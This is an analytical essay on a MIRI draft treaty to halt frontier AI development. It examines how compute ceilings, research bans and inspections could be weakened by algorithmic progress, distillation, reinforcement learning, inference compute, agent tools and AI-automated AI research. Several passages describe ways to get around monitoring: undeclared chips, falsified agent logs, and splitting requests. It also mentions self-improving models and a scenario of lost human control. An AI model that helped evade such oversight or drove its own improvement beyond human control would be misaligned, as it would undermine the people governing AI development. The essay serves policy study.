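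Epoch AI also doubts that "algorithmic progress" is the right name for these efficiency gains. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But their designs don't differ enough to explain that. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute.

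Better data would be harder for a treaty to stop than a new network design. The MIRI draft includes data curation and generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so a ban on improving those methods would presumably cover both. But a company cleaning up text for a permitted medical model does much the same work as one preparing text for a chatbot.

### Why the draft also bans research

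Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that they aren't excited about it. They include it because limiting compute alone would let capability keep growing through better methods.

Steady progress would also make the limit harder to police. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have roughly the computing power of 50 to 160 home computers, so after about three and a half to four and a half years, one home computer could do what 16 H100s do now. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, this would take less than two years. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

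Sudden progress worries them more. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A second jump of that size would shorten the 5.7 years in the table to 3.9, and one at the top of the range would shorten it to 2.2. Steady progress of threefold a year would give the treaty's agency plenty of warning that its limits were failing, but a jump might give almost none.

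Finally, the drafters worry that an AI method not based on deep learning might need so little compute that it would stay below any FLOP limit.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training across many sites, or to evade the thresholds
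- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical agency sorts restricted research into controlled and banned work. Governments must monitor controlled work and make it available for review. Members may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular use, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or a robot for one task, stays legal if it doesn't advance general ability.

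Better chips don't loosen the draft's limits, which are set in operations for training runs and in speed for clusters. But they do make cheating cheaper, and the restrictions on chips help prevent that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $135,000 five years later.

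The drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about designing nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out alone. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Such information is also of little use without uranium or plutonium, while a better training method could be a few pages of code that runs on chips anyone may own.

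### If the research ban leaks

The drafters think the ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. An unfamiliar technique in the code of a monitored run would also suggest that somebody had broken the ban.

Suppose the ban is only partly effective, and a share s of normal progress continues. The formula becomes:

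years until it fits under the limit = ln(D ÷ C) ÷ (s × ln(g))

So if half of normal progress continues, the limit lasts twice as long, and if a tenth continues, it lasts ten times as long. The table applies this to the 500-fold gap between Grok 4 and the ceiling.

| Share of normal progress that continues | If normal is 3-fold a year | If normal is 10-fold a year | If normal is 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
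| All of it | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Half | 11 years | 5.4 years | 4.5 years |
| A fifth | 28 years | 13 years | 11 years |
| A tenth | 57 years | 27 years | 22 years |

The drafters want a halt that could last for decades. That gap would stay open for thirty years only if methods improved by no more than 1.23-fold a year. This is about a fifth of normal progress if methods normally improve threefold a year, as the draft estimates, but only about a thirteenth if they improve 16-fold, as MIRI later estimated. The research ban would have to work much better in the second case.

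If a secret improvement leaks, it can't be used in a monitored run unless the agency whitelists it, but nobody checks the code of smaller runs. Leaks would therefore weaken the lower threshold most, and the table at the start of this section shows that threshold becoming ineffective sooner than the ceiling. Leaks would also help anyone willing to train in secret.

The agency could respond by lowering the thresholds, which it can do quickly in an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit, and notes that the European Commission can already update its FLOP threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But after each reduction, inspectors would have to look for even smaller clusters, and a quick legal procedure doesn't make those easier to find. If methods improved threefold a year and the agency kept pace, a ceiling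 of 10^24 would fall to 10^22 in just over four years.

### Would a ceiling starve the experiments?

Some people think a compute limit would slow algorithmic progress by itself. If so, a treaty might need a weaker research ban, or none.

A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computing had never become cheaper, most of the celebrated innovations would not have happened, however clever the researchers were. Published papers present the insight but leave out much of the trial and error behind it, which people could afford only because chips improved. When compute is scarce, researchers tend to spend their time on small, hand-made tweaks with no lasting value. Another participant agrees that experiments might never have taken place had they been more expensive, but still expects hardware restrictions to fail eventually.

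Experiments offer some support for the idea that algorithmic gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design, at different scales. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a combined gain of more than 20,000-fold from the transformer and later improvements. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas came from two, whose benefits grew as developers scaled up, and a compute ceiling would stop those benefits from growing further.

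Large experiments may also be needed to tell good ideas from bad ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

However, Epoch AI observes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. The historical data also doesn't show researchers running out of ideas. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after various dates and found no clear slowdown after the transformer was introduced.

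A ceiling on the size of each run also leaves room for many experiments. With 1,000 H100s, a laboratory could do about 3,100 runs of 10^22 FLOP in a year, none of which would exceed the Monitored Threshold. The largest experiments in Gundlach's study took 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in about a minute, and they were enough to show that the transformer scales better. If the experiments behind the next advance like the transformer are that small, counting chips won't reveal them. A limit on the number of chips, such as the hardwired pause, would restrict experiments much more than a limit on each run.

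A ceiling mostly suppresses methods that would not weaken it. A technique that works only above 10^24 FLOP is no help to someone training below that level, and researchers can test the techniques that do help without exceeding it. Some methods, however, are shown to work in large models before anyone uses them in small ones. OpenAI's o1, which probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, showed what reasoning training could do, and Alibaba later used such training in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A ceiling would block that route, so it would probably slow progress somewhat, but there is little reason to think it could replace the research ban.

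AI systems that do research could weaken the compute bottleneck. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that algorithmic progress is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI might automate fairly early. Epoch AI's author thinks a shortage of compute would restrain even automated researchers, but gives about a 15% chance that they would produce a roughly 100,000-fold gain in one year. At that pace, the 500-fold gap would close in about six and a half months.

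### Where the extrapolation is weakest

The formula can compound a yearly rate over any period, but nobody has observed such a rate holding for long. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that nine years of progress at their rate should have been equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, partly because nobody spent huge sums on training a language model in 2014. They warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods can make a tiny model as good as a huge one.

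That makes the last column of the first table less reliable than the middle one. If gains grow with scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, they are smaller at 10^22 FLOP than at 10^24, and the lower threshold would last longer than the table shows. But the 2024 study found that the transformer's advantage hardly changed with scale, rising only from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. Neither result is strong, because Gundlach's came from runs at least 10,000 times smaller than the Monitored Threshold and the 2024 figure depends on a formula that the researchers chose in advance.

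Yearly gains may not multiply as the formula assumes, either. If one year's methods cut the compute needed for good translation tenfold, and the next year's do the same for mathematics, no single ability needs a hundred times less compute. An index that replaces old benchmarks with new ones could still show a hundredfold reduction.

Nobody knows D for superintelligence, the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, it would fit under the MIRI ceiling after 8.4 years of threefold progress a year, or 2.2 years at sixtyfold. If it would take 10^30, it would fit after 12.6 or 3.4 years. Even if the drafters have underestimated the compute needed by a factor of 100, the ceiling would hold for only about four more years at the slow rate and about one more at the fast rate.

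## How can capability grow without a new run above the limit?

The MIRI draft would ban training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP but allow continued use of all larger models that already exist. The drafters counted 50 to 100 of these in mid-2025. The draft treats any model created before it enters into force as an existing model, so the longer negotiations take, the more capable the permitted models will be. If the treaty took effect at the end of 2026, more large models would remain in use, including much stronger ones.

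A limit on training compute holds capability in place only if nobody can make existing models much better and those models can't help build better ones. A small example came in late 2026, when Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

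### What the drafters assumed

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore only have to check that nobody was training a new model, which is much simpler than checking what a running model is being used for.

In the drafters' view, controls would have to cover inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development. They also warn that checking what chips are being used for might become impossible if companies keep advancing for long enough before a treaty. Whether limits on training would be enough therefore depends partly on how close the models of 2026 are to automating AI research.

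### How much AI research do the models of 2026 do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives some of the most detailed public evidence on the use of AI in AI development. Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of this development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. If the trend went far enough, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people, but Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet."

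Part of Anthropic's evidence comes from public tests. One benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the most METR's tests can measure. But Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

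The company's internal figures are more direct. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the bottleneck has moved to the people who review the code, and that Anthropic sees this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a longer process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

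Here p is the share of total time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that ten times faster, their work as a whole goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the work could go only twice as fast. Claude could therefore write most of the code without doubling the pace of research. To go beyond that, AI would have to speed up other work too, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

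Outside researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* are sceptical. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, takes the figures on code as a sign that the technology is helpful and sees no cause for concern. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing to be far ahead, and nobody outside the company can check most of its numbers.

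The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is less dismissive. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this will accelerate capabilities, and they complain that much of the best information stays inside AI companies.

Amodei has grown more worried over the year. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he described self-improvement as "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet fully autonomous. By the end of November, he thought AI still couldn't build its own successor but might be able to soon.

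None of this shows that the models of 2026 could produce a superintelligence on their own, or even that they have doubled the speed of research. But the drafters would want to control inference once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development. That is a weaker condition, and a model that writes most of a leading company's code comes fairly close to meeting it. Negotiators at the end of 2026 couldn't assume that the judgement of August 2025 still held. They would have to test the existing models on AI research first, or plan from the start to control some of what those models do.

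### A research ban written for people

Article VIII bans certain research regardless of who or what performs it, so a laboratory that used AI agents to develop better training methods would break the treaty. This would be hard to detect because Article IX relies mostly on monitoring people. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many. But AI agents have no employment records, and the evidence of what they did would be logs that their owner keeps and could falsify.

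If models could do researchers' work, the number of human researchers would matter little, as a rough calculation shows. At the speed the drafters assume, 1,000 H100s perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations a year. Chips run slower than that when generating text, so suppose they reach a tenth of it. Running a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, they would produce some 42 trillion tokens a year. A person who thought at ten tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk, would need more than half a million working years to produce as much. DeepSeek-V3 isn't good enough to replace a researcher, and more text doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. But if a model were good enough, one mid-sized data centre running it could supply far more labour than the whole frontier industry employs.

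The agents would also need chips for their experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* describes the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, in which models can fully improve themselves and the pace of progress depends almost entirely on available compute. If that is right, a limit on the total number of chips would slow AI-led research far more than a limit on each training run. But *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk published on an online forum, argues that abundant AI labour could greatly speed up improvements made after pre-training, even without a massive increase in compute for experiments.

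The draft also has a gap in its testing rules. Article XIII lets the Coalition Technical Body require tests of models created through declared training within the treaty's limits. This doesn't cover models trained before the treaty unless someone trains them further. The agency could therefore require tests of a small new model but would have no clear power to require them for a far more capable old one.

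### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at problems rather than from existing text, as it does in pre-training. The developer sets problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or code with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and the training code adjusts the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model tends to write longer chains of reasoning and to backtrack when something fails, because such attempts scored better.

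The gains can be large. DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same pre-trained model, and its January 2025 report on R1 compares their scores. On the 2024 problems of a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, V3 got 39% right and R1 got 80%. On graduate-level science questions, V3 got 59% and R1 got 72%. Mathematics probably gains more because a program can check every answer.

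The draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would prohibit a course of training as large as R1's, but a good deal would still fit underneath. At 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, one attempt of 10,000 tokens by a model with 37 billion active parameters costs:

8 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^4 ≈ 3 × 10^15 FLOP

A developer could make about 34 million such attempts within the ceiling, enough for 16 attempts at each of two million problems. Inspectors would have to approve the run, but it would not exceed any of the draft's numerical limits.

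A treaty would have to settle whether discarded attempts count as part of the run, which Article II leaves open. Suppose the model writes 16 attempts at each problem and the developer trains only on the best one. For each parameter and each token of that best attempt, training takes 6 FLOP and generating all 16 attempts takes 32 FLOP. Leaving out generation would miss about five-sixths of the compute. Scher and colleagues also worry that a major innovation could make much better use of fine-tuning.

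### Training on another model's outputs

Copying good reasoning from a model that already has it takes much less compute than discovering it through reinforcement learning. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains another model (the student) on the answers. The student learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training text that a model has written.

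DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same model, an openly published one from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning of its own, that model got 47% on the mathematics competition. After training on answers from R1, it got 73%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for this. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

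One pass would use less than a sixth of the compute set by the Monitored Threshold, and three passes would use less than half. Under the draft, anyone could run these passes on an old model without telling a government, and the post-training ceiling would not apply.

Inspectors would have more control over runs above 10^22 FLOP, because the agency could simply leave distillation off the AI Technique Whitelist.

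The owner of a teacher model can also try to prevent distillation, as long as the model runs only on the owner's computers. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He is concerned about China catching up with American companies, but under a treaty the same measures would make it harder for small new models to gain the abilities of large old ones. The measures can't work if anyone can download the teacher's parameters, as with R1.

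### How European law adds up compute

Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training compute or also post-training and the compute a model uses once it is running. The European Union's AI Act goes further than the MIRI draft in counting cumulative compute across the activities meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

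Suppose a developer trains a student model with five billion parameters on a trillion tokens, all generated by a teacher model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training the student takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes another 7.4 × 10^22.

| What goes into the count | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training, the likeliest reading of the MIRI draft | 3 × 10^22 |
| The same plus the writing of the training text, as in the AI Act | 1.0 × 10^23 |
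| The same plus the teacher's pre-training | 3.4 × 10^24 |

The European method more than triples the figure but still leaves out 97% of the compute used to produce the student. A treaty that also counted the teacher's training would put this student far over the ceiling, along with nearly every other model that learned from a large one. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, often without a label, so many developers couldn't tell how much of their data came from a teacher.

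The draft doesn't clearly add up the compute from many small training runs on one model, and a cumulative count would work better against them. The European approach would add up the runs when one company does all the training before it releases the model. The drafters could extend that rule to everything done to a model since the treaty began, whoever did it. But this would require some record of the small runs, and the draft doesn't require records below the Monitored Threshold.

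European law is more lenient toward outsiders who modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so an outsider could have done all the reinforcement learning that produced R1 without exceeding that threshold. This may be sensible for a rule that requires paperwork, but it would be far too loose for a ban.

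### More computation at the moment of use

A model can also do better without any change to its parameters if its owner spends more compute on each answer. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can make many attempts and pick the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and somebody can tell which one is right, then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

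A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Someone who needs only one success, such as a hacker looking for a way into a network, can therefore find an unreliable model very useful.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model scored 74% on the same mathematics competition with one attempt per problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. A thousand times the compute added 19 points, so the returns diminish. They also depend on being able to recognise a good answer, which is easy for code with tests but hard for a theory about how to train models, where checking may require a long experiment.

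Reinforcement learning and inference compute add to each other's effects. V3 improved so much when it was trained into R1 partly because it learned to use much longer answers, so the scores in DeepSeek's report reflect some extra inference as well as extra training.

The MIRI draft doesn't count any of this, but Scher and colleagues recognize the risk. They describe OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that large amounts of compute may no longer be necessary to improve AI in the way their plan assumes, and think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. In their commentary, they also want the research ban to cover better algorithms for inference. Article VIII is less clear, since it mentions methods for *training* general-purpose AI. Its list isn't exhaustive, so the technical agency could probably add inference methods, but a government that wanted to continue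 such research could argue that the ban doesn't cover it.

A treaty could count inference toward the limit, but total inference mostly measures how popular a model is. DeepSeek-V3 reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 13.5 billion answers of a thousand tokens. A service that gave 100 million harmless answers a day would reach that total in four and a half months, while a team that made a thousand attempts at each of a few hundred dangerous problems would stay far below it. A limit on the compute used for a single problem would target the danger more directly, but the model's owner could split one problem into many requests, and inspectors would have to read the requests to notice.

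### Tools built around a model

By itself, a language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes, and feeds back the results so the model can decide on the next step. The program may also give the model a web browser, let it save notes, or start several copies that divide up the work. None of this changes the model's parameters.

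The benefit of these enhancements varies a lot by task. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on a large set of real software problems. It solved about 1% when given files found by a search, and about 12% when it could browse, edit and run the code using an interface built for the purpose. If such enhancements are equivalent to the 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute that Heim and Koessler cited, a new model trained at the ceiling would perform some tasks as well as one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is about the scale of GPT-4.

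Developers of existing models have probably already made most of the easy gains. But a model's tools can keep improving for years after its training ends, and old models would benefit. Saved notes can also partly substitute for training, since an agent that records its mistakes may avoid repeating them without any change to its parameters.

The draft's definitions leave all this out, and the whitelist applies only to training runs. Including it would be hard, because a useful agent program can be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, and a company that connects a chatbot to its own database is doing much the same thing. Scher and colleagues settle for having the agency monitor new ways of getting more out of old models, since a new prompting method might make an old AI much better at something critical.

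Even monitoring would be difficult with current knowledge. Fist and colleagues point out that people outside the frontier companies have a poor understanding of how drivers of progress, such as better data, more reinforcement learning or size, produce new abilities. An agency that saw an old model suddenly improve might not know which driver to restrict.

### Where a lower number would help

Lowering the FLOP limits would do something about reinforcement learning, less about distillation and nothing about the rest.

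| Route | What the draft counts | Effect of a lower FLOP limit | A rule that might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on an old model | All post-training; discarded attempts unclear | Catches smaller courses of training | Add up all runs on a model, including discarded attempts |
| Training on another model's outputs | The student's own training | Small, because the student needs so little | Restrict the training data as well as the compute |
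| More compute per answer | Nothing | None | Limits on chips, or on what they may run |
| Tools around a model | Nothing | None | Regular retesting of old models with current tools |
| AI-led AI research | Only the experiments that are training runs | Makes each experiment smaller, not rarer | A ban on that use, or a cap on total training compute |

If the agency cut the post-training ceiling to 10^22 FLOP, a developer could legally make 3.4 million of the attempts in the earlier example, down from 34 million. Sixteen undeclared chips could still exceed that ceiling in about a week. To stop a distillation like DeepSeek's, the ceiling would have to be below 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, an amount of computation a single H100 could perform in about 18 days. By MIRI's comparison with home hardware, an ordinary computer with enough memory could do it in two to six months, which no treaty could police. A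 lower FLOP limit also couldn't replace the draft's limits on cluster size and the bandwidth between clusters, which address training spread over many small sites.

Limiting AI-led research would require a rule about how models are used. Amodei has proposed one for American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to advance the next one, except for safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. He would also prefer to let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute, though he doesn't specify the thresholds. A waiting period would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, but would let it continue. In a treaty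 meant to halt development, the equivalent would be a permanent ban on using existing models to help develop new ones.

Anthropic already keeps to a shorter version, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later ones more capable. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work is safety research and therefore exempt. A treaty would have the same problem on a larger scale. A request for an AI system to fix the code that feeds data into a training run would look the same whether it was for a banned project, a permitted medical model or a safety experiment.

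So far, American bills would only require companies to report information. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports about models that a company uses only internally, including any that has shown without prompting that it can materially accelerate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Negotiators could use such reports to check whether the assumption of August 2025 still holds, even if the bills restrict nothing.

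Inspectors in a declared data centre could check more than that by rerunning some of the owner's work. But the drafters also want inspectors to see only what they need and no sensitive user data, and it is hard to tell AI research from other programming without reading people's requests. A cap on the total training compute a laboratory may use in a year would be less intrusive. It would restrict the experiments that AI-led research depends on, and inspectors could check it without judging each experiment's purpose. But it wouldn't stop research into better prompts and tools, which needs hardly any training.

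The bluntest rule is a limit on chips. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could run an old model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but only at a modest scale. Replacing a research industry with AI agents would take a large data centre, which inspectors can find. Article VI lets the Executive Council limit the yearly production of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile enough to build superintelligence quickly. The same power could be used to limit the world's inference capacity, but this would burden everyone who uses existing models for ordinary work. The drafters chose a more permissive treaty partly to avoid that burden, which will be harder to do if existing models become more capable before a treaty takes effect.
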